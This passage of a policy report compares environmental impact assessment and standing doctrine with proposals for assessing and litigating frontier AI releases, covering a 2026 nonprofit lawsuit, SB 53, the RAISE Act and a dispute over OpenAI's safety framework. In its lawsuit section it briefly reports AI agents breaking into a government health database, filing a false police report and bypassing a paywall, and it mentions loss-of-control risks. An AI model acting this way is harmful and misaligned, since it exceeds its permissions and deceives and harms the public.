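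Christopher Wood and Carys Jones (1997) used documents and interviews to study 40 planning decisions by British local authorities. Environmental assessment seldom turned an approval into a refusal. Its influence was gradual and showed more in modifications and planning conditions than in whether a project was approved. This could mean that assessment failed, because the authorities mostly did what they would have done anyway, or that developers had already removed the worst features from their proposals. A study of final decisions can't distinguish between these explanations.

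Matthew Cashmore and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2004 review of the international research. They found that assessment had a fairly limited influence on whether authorities approved projects and usually led to moderate design changes. They thought it might also have slower effects, such as changing how officials and developers think about the next project, but researchers had hardly any theory of how this would happen and little evidence that it did.

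More recent work has not closed that gap. Loomis and Dziedzic (2018), in *Evaluating EIA systems' effectiveness*, found that researchers had paid much more attention to whether assessments followed the required procedure than to what the assessments changed. It is easier to check that a report contains a chapter on alternatives than to find out whether anyone seriously considered them.

On the available evidence, assessment commonly leads to small improvements and occasionally to large ones. Abandoned projects are the hardest to interpret. The Forest Service won the Methow Valley case, but the developers never built the ski resort, because they faced years of further opposition and a dispute over water. NEPA contributed to the delay, but a count of refused permits would not include the project.

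### Who can go to court

A case about another ski resort set the basic rule on standing, the right to have a federal court hear a challenge. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company planned a resort at Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada, and the Sierra Club sued the government to stop it. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Club had to show that the resort would injure it or its members, and that a long-standing interest in nature was not enough. The injury did not have to be financial, so a member who hiked in the valley could qualify if the resort would spoil its beauty for them.

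The Club had deliberately avoided relying on individual hikers because it hoped to win a broader rule. It then amended its complaint to mention members who used the valley, and the case went on. Disney eventually lost interest, and in 1978 Congress added Mineral King to Sequoia National Park.

*Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) made the test stricter. Two members of a conservation group had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see rare animals, and said that American-funded projects there would harm the species. They intended to go back but had no definite plans. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing. A person who sues must show three things:

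- an injury that is concrete and has either happened or is imminent
- a causal link between the injury and the conduct in question
- a likelihood that a ruling in their favour would help

The last two conditions would end most NEPA cases if applied strictly, because an agency that corrects its statement may approve the same project again. The Court therefore relaxed them for people with a procedural right. In its example, someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam may sue over a missing statement without proving that the statement would stop the dam, and even if the dam is many years from completion. The neighbour still needs a concrete interest of their own, such as a house that the reservoir might flood.

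European law makes it easier for associations to sue than US law does. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on information, participation and justice in environmental matters, gives the public concerned a right to challenge decisions on projects that need an assessment. Environmental organisations that meet the conditions in national law count as having a sufficient interest, so they do not need to identify a member whom the project would harm, such as a hiker who uses the land. Proceedings must not be prohibitively expensive. The EU has written these rules into its directive, but the United States never joined the convention.

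Countries have sometimes resisted giving environmental associations broad rights to sue. Germany let them sue only over rules that protected individuals' own rights, which ruled out most arguments about nature. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice found this restriction unlawful in a case that Friends of the Earth had brought over a coal-fired power station at Lünen. The association then successfully challenged the permit in a German court, but the company obtained a new permit and the power station opened in 2013.

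### Do lawsuits improve decisions?

Taylor's study supports the case for lawsuits, since the specialists could not have influenced the engineers without the threat of a lawsuit. A single lawsuit can also affect projects that no one has challenged. In *Calvert Cliffs'* (1971), which Xuereb discusses, an appeals court held that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider the environmental effects of nuclear power plants even if nobody raised them, and the Commission had to rewrite its licensing rules for every plant.

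Supporters of lawsuits can also point out that they are rare. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, examined 1,499 federal court cases and estimated that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. This average includes a huge number of routine decisions, however. Bennon and Wilson (2023) examined 355 large energy and transport projects that had completed a full federal study between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of these projects in court, and nearly two thirds of the solar farms. Both findings can be true, but the second is more relevant to developers of large projects.

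*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (Chiappa et al., 2024) reviewed 387 appeal cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that an average of 4.2 years passed between the environmental review and the end of the appeal. Agencies won about 80% of the cases, and the paper argues that the system mostly delays lawful projects. Work can often continue during a case, so construction did not necessarily stop for that long. The agencies' success rate also doesn't prove that the threat of a lawsuit was useless, since agencies that fear one may write better reviews and win more often. But the rate suggests that many opponents sue for the delay as well as for a better study.

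Fear of court also makes the documents longer. Karkkainen argues that agencies substitute quantity for quality because opponents can attack them for leaving something out but not for including too much. The railway statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, and the appeals court still ruled against it. A resident with 45 days to comment would have had to read 80 pages a day to finish it, and the useful findings may have been buried in the appendices.

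Delay can itself harm the environment. C2ES Action (2026), which campaigns for clean energy, supported the new Act partly because modelling it had commissioned showed lower carbon emissions from electricity. Xuereb argues, on the other side, that weaker reviews shift the burdens of development onto people who live nearby rather than removing them. Both arguments are plausible, and the balance will depend on whether developers use the faster process mainly for solar farms or for oil wells.

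No study has compared similar projects with and without the threat of a lawsuit and measured the environmental results. The evidence of delay and excess paperwork is therefore stronger than the evidence of better outcomes, partly because days and pages are easier to count than environmental damage that was prevented. The research does support the narrower claim that agencies take a procedure more seriously when somebody can enforce it.

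For this reason, the new limit on remedies matters more than the deadline. Bookbinder (2026), a fierce critic of the October version of the bill, conceded that 150 days is ample for anyone who has followed the process. But if a court can only send a review back, an agency that skips the hard questions risks little more than having to answer them later, perhaps after construction is finished. IFP's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, which argues for fewer lawsuits, raised this problem with an earlier bill that had the same remedy. Sankar (2026), writing for Earthjustice, which represents environmental organisations in court, went further in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* and predicted that the law would become almost impossible to enforce against an agency acting in bad faith.

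### What could carry over to AI models

The comparison of alternatives would be the easiest feature to copy. Before it released Astra, OpenAI could have published the likely effects of four options: general release with the advanced cyber functions, general release without them, access for vetted specialists only, and a wait until maintainers had repaired the most dangerous flaws. OpenAI combined the second and third. A published comparison would have shown hospitals and software maintainers why it rejected the fourth. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI only assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient for the release it plans.

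AI assessment could also adopt public comment, with written answers to the main objections. The Danish hearings suggest that outsiders would raise matters the developer had overlooked. A company could leave out details that would help attackers. A 45-day comment period would have lasted longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, but a company could consult on a type of function before it has a finished model. The questions about an image editor that accepts photographs of strangers hardly change from one version to the next, and American agencies already write broad statements that cover many similar projects.

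Safety policies already contain something like Karkkainen's penalty default, since a higher rating brings more work. A developer can avoid the rating by removing a dangerous ability, which protects people, or merely by interpreting its test results generously. Only later checks can show which it did, and AI companies can make these checks sooner than road builders can. Culhane's team had to track down finished projects years later. OpenAI could forecast how often ChatGPT will mishandle a conversation about suicide, then compare the forecast with a sample of real conversations within weeks.

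Three other features of environmental assessment transfer poorly to frontier AI. The first is its connection to a public approval. NEPA applies to government decisions, and courts review those decisions. Neither American nor EU law generally requires a developer to obtain a permit before releasing a general-purpose model, so a court would usually have no approval to cancel or send back. A legislature could create an approval requirement, but if it required only the assessment, the company alone would have to consider the resulting document.

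A dam also has a fixed site, so its neighbours can be identified. Officials can put a notice in the local newspaper, and a court can see whose house might flood. Most of the people a chatbot might harm cannot be identified by where they live. Someone who fears that a stranger will one day use a model to attack the local hospital is in a position more like that of the travellers in *Lujan* than that of the dam's neighbour. Some groups are easier to identify, such as the volunteers who maintain a widely used program or the teenagers who already use an app.

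The last difference is speed. Danish assessments took about 22 months on average, and those for infrastructure projects took up to two and a half years, which is longer than many models stay in use. Early changes also depend on having a design on paper that is still cheap to alter. The nearest equivalent for a model comes before training, when the developer chooses the data and the abilities it wants, but nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. An assessor could examine the plan then and return when the first test results arrive.

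Flooding a valley for a dam is irreversible, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it the same day, which partly offsets the risk of releasing it quickly. A late assessment of a model can therefore still prevent harm, unless the developer has published the weights and others have kept copies.

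## The November 2026 lawsuit and who can challenge a release

Frontier models, unlike dams, usually have no permit for opponents to challenge. Four nonprofits sued in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to stop the next generation of models, relying on a general California law against unfair business practices.

### What the nonprofits want

Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

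Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by alleging that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. It then quotes the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

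California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" part, a plaintiff can treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. The nonprofits base their claim on public nuisance, an old rule against interfering with the health or property of a whole community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including letting AI improve itself and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

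The nonprofits ask the court for two prohibitions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the filing. The second would bar them from letting AI systems independently carry out or direct research into more capable ones.

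The first prohibition would be hard to apply. If a new model were better at mathematics but worse at finding software flaws, the judge would have to decide whether it was more capable overall. The order could also keep a worse product in use. A freeze imposed before the release of GPT-6 Astra would have left the public with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less capable, refused far fewer jailbreaks and did worse in tests of how it treated teenagers.

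The case has barely started. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (18 November 2026) covered only the filing, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

### Lost money or property

Before a California judge considers any of this, the nonprofits have to show that they have standing, which is the right to have a court decide their claim. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used the law to demand settlements from car repair shops and other small businesses over trivial breaches, and voters then narrowed it. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

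The loss of money or property can be small, but it must have already happened. Someone who paid more for a product because of a false label meets this requirement. Fear of a pandemic, however well founded, does not count as such a loss. A person killed in a catastrophe would have suffered much more than an economic loss, but an order stopping development would then come too late to prevent it.

Public nuisance law has a similar obstacle. It covers harms that affect many people at once, but in California a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in some special way. Otherwise, they must leave the case to a public official. The nonprofits may argue that they need only satisfy the Unfair Competition Law's own test, since they are suing under that law. The companies will probably reply that the plaintiffs can't use that law to avoid the special injury rule.

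### The federal test

In federal court, the nonprofits would have to meet the *Lujan* test of injury, causation and likely redress. An injury shared by many people can still support a case. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over greenhouse gases, even though climate change affects everyone, because the state was already losing coastal land to the sea.

Standing is harder to establish when the harm is a catastrophe that may never happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", although it has sometimes accepted a substantial risk instead. Judges find it easier to accept a small risk if it falls on many people separately. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court considered a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. According to an expert, the government's decision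 to allow its continued use gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The environmental group that sued had nearly half a million members, so the court could expect two to four of them to fall ill, and it held that the group had standing.

Suppose instead that each of 500,000 members faces the same 1 in 200,000 chance of dying, but in a single catastrophe that would kill them all. The expected number of victims is 2.5 in both cases. If the cancers occur independently, the chance that at least one member falls ill is about 92%, while the chance that the catastrophe harms any member is 0.0005%. A judge looking for a probable injury to at least one member would find it in the cancer case but not in the catastrophe case, even though each member is equally likely to be harmed in both and the catastrophe's harm is worse.

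Amodei's 25% estimate would change the calculation, but he did not say that going "really, really badly" meant death, give a date, or attribute the danger to one company's next model. A court would also have to follow a long causal chain. A biological attack, for example, requires an attacker as well as a model, and perhaps a laboratory that sold the materials. An order against five American companies would leave other developers free to continue, though a plaintiff does not have to show that the order would eliminate the danger.

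Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers doubted whether anyone could sue before a disaster. Their doubts are more persuasive for federal courts than for California's, which do not have to apply the federal test for standing. If the companies moved the case to federal court and the nonprofits failed that test, the judge would normally have to send the case back to state court.

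### The plaintiffs' best answer

The nonprofits can claim standing without relying on the catastrophe. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with harms threatened by the companies' models. Staff time costs money, so the diversion is a loss they have already suffered.

California's highest court accepted such an argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association believed that the health insurer Aetna was unlawfully pressing doctors not to refer patients outside its network. The association's staff spent more than 200 hours advising doctors about the policy. The court held that this time could count as lost money or property if the association was responding to a threat to its existing mission and the time was separate from work on the lawsuit.

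The same argument would probably fail in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that groups opposed to abortion could not create standing to sue by spending money to study and campaign against the government's rules on an abortion drug.

Under the California rule, the nonprofits will need good records. A group that works on child safety could show that it cancelled a school programme because parents needed help with chatbots. An organisation founded to campaign on AI would find it harder to show that it diverted anything, since AI was its planned work. The plaintiffs must also connect the time and money they spent to the practices they want to stop. Time spent helping families after a chatbot gave dangerous advice is connected to existing products, but not clearly to building the next one.

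Even if the nonprofits have standing, they may not get the freeze they want. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, points out that it is easier to prove that AI is dangerous than that a court may suspend a whole kind of technological development. California judges can refuse an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy or take over the work of a regulator. A freeze on five of the world's largest AI developers is an obvious candidate for refusal. A judge worried about the incidents could instead issue a narrower order, such as one keeping test agents off the internet until the companies had secured them.

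The rules on standing can also favour people who want AI to develop faster. In September a separate antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Subscribers may well fail to prove that the agreement existed, but someone who has paid $20 for a chatbot can show a loss more easily than someone who fears for their life.

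### Laws that make companies keep their policies

In a less ambitious challenge, a plaintiff would argue only that a company had not followed its own frontier safety policy. California and New York have turned parts of these policies into legal duties but left enforcement almost entirely to public authorities.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a frontier safety policy and comply with it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment before or when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, requiring large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their policies, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

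| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Catastrophic harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
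| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

In both states the incident must also involve certain kinds of dangerous conduct, such as expert help with a weapon or escape from human control. This requirement ruled out Grok's images. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments lowered New York's maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. It would be a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google, so embarrassment probably deters them more than the fine.

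New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write rules and enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use these powers to make companies define vague terms in their policies, whereas an attorney general can dispute those terms only after a suspected breach.

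Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Reporting is useful for the victim of an attack, but it does not entitle them to an investigation or even an answer. The law also defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or physical injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground, though it might have on another.

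Employees have more protection. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employer about a violation or a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the investigation. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover legal fees if they win.

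SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or a group such as Public Citizen, where people often turn when officials ignore them. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's labour law protects employees, former employees and contractors who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety.

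### The Midas Project against OpenAI

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by failing to follow its own published policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and was treating it as High in cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving inside the company, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

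OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with the ability to act independently over long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. But OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability, so it used substitute measures.

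The Midas Project found the problem by comparing two public documents, which is what a transparency law is supposed to make possible. But it could not obtain OpenAI's internal tests, make the company explain them, or sue for the penalty. California's attorney general would not say whether an investigation was under way, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed.

OpenAI's reading of the framework is possible, so the lack of a penalty doesn't prove that the attorney general neglected the case. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and explained what it meant after a critic had relied on it. Courts often interpret ambiguous contract terms against whoever drafted them, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety policies. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later showed that the danger the safeguards were meant to prevent was real, but it involved other models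 and doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law in February.

A private group might try to enforce SB 53 indirectly by suing under the Unfair Competition Law and using a violation of SB 53 as the basis for its claim, as the nonprofits have done with public nuisance. SB 53 reserves its civil penalties for the attorney general, but it is less clear whether that stops a private plaintiff from seeking an order to comply, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. The group would still need to have lost money or property. A narrow case of this kind would have a better chance than a demand to freeze development.

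### When the government objects

A state attorney general can sue without being a victim. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under a state consumer law that allows such cases "in the public interest". In September the state asked for an order to stop OpenAI from building new models unless an outside body oversaw the work, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It had been restricting training since the summer for its own reasons, so the timing does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause. Claims Journal reports that the eight states that sued in October want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

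The federal government can restrict a model much faster than the nonprofits, which may spend years asking a court for the same kind of restriction. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government lifted the restriction and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days later. This was closest to step 4 on the outcome scale.

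The main advantage of letting the state object is speed, but it also lets the state choose which dangers matter, which is the main disadvantage. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so officials could not sensibly use them to protect a teenager from a companion chatbot or a woman from fake nudes. American law also exempts most decisions under these controls from the usual rules on public comment and court review. If the government withdrew a model for a poor reason or restored one too early, the people affected would therefore have little chance to contest the decision.

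### Gaps in remedy in Britain

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights drew attention to gaps in the remedies for people whose rights AI has harmed. The Human Rights Act can leave such a gap. It lets a victim sue a public authority, such as a council that relies on a discriminatory system to allocate housing, but generally not a private company that made the system or sells a chatbot directly to the public.

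That person has to find another law that covers the harm. Data protection law may help if the company misused personal data, and equality law if it discriminated in providing a service. Neither helps a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot that complies with both. As with Ofcom and Grok, a regulator may also find that part of the product is outside its powers. The committee can recommend that Parliament fill these gaps but can't award anyone a remedy.

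### Should more people be able to sue?

Lawmakers could give more people standing to challenge a model before its release. The case for this is strongest where companies have repeatedly overlooked a harm. Families could sue over chatbots only after their children had died, although OpenAI had already warned that users might become emotionally reliant on its model. A representative for teenagers with the right to demand an answer might have raised the danger while it was still easy to fix.

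Catastrophic risks provide a different argument for earlier challenges. Courts usually let people take risks and make them pay for any damage, on the theory that this makes them careful. This doesn't work if the damage is more than the company and its insurers could pay for. Anthropic's warning to investors therefore supports earlier challenges, whatever the merits of the nonprofits' proposed freeze.

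Opponents can point to California before 2004, when a law that let anyone sue attracted people who wanted settlements more than safer products. Rivals could also use such a right to delay each other's releases. Even a sincere challenge does harm if it delays a vaccine researcher's access to a better model or keeps an older, less safe one in use.

These cases are harder than a dispute about a road because important evidence may need to stay secret. To prove that Astra was too dangerous to release, a plaintiff would want the results of its attacks on browsers and operating systems. Those results could help criminals until the software's maintainers had fixed the flaws. A judge can restrict such evidence to lawyers and experts, but the public then cannot judge whether the court was right.

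Judges would also have to choose between experts who disagree about the same evidence. METR and Anthropic could not say with confidence whether AI had already doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. A judge with no technical training would be unlikely to do better after a few days of testimony. When courts decide difficult questions about medicines and aircraft, they usually start from a regulator's findings or an accident that has already happened.

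A narrower right would avoid much of this. People could challenge a company for breaking a specific promise in its published policy, or for leaving a foreseeable harm out of its assessment. A regulator would have to answer within a set time, and a court could then review the answer. In the Midas Project's case, OpenAI would have had to show the regulator how it had tested whether its model could act independently. In Grok's case, a women's group could have asked why xAI did not mention sexualised pictures of real people in its assessment.

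If outsiders could enforce companies' promises, companies would have an incentive to promise less, and could choose wording as loose as Anthropic's "strongly consider". SB 53 does not prevent this, because it lets a developer change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A right to challenge broken promises would therefore need a legal minimum for what the policies cover, including harms to individuals as well as catastrophes.
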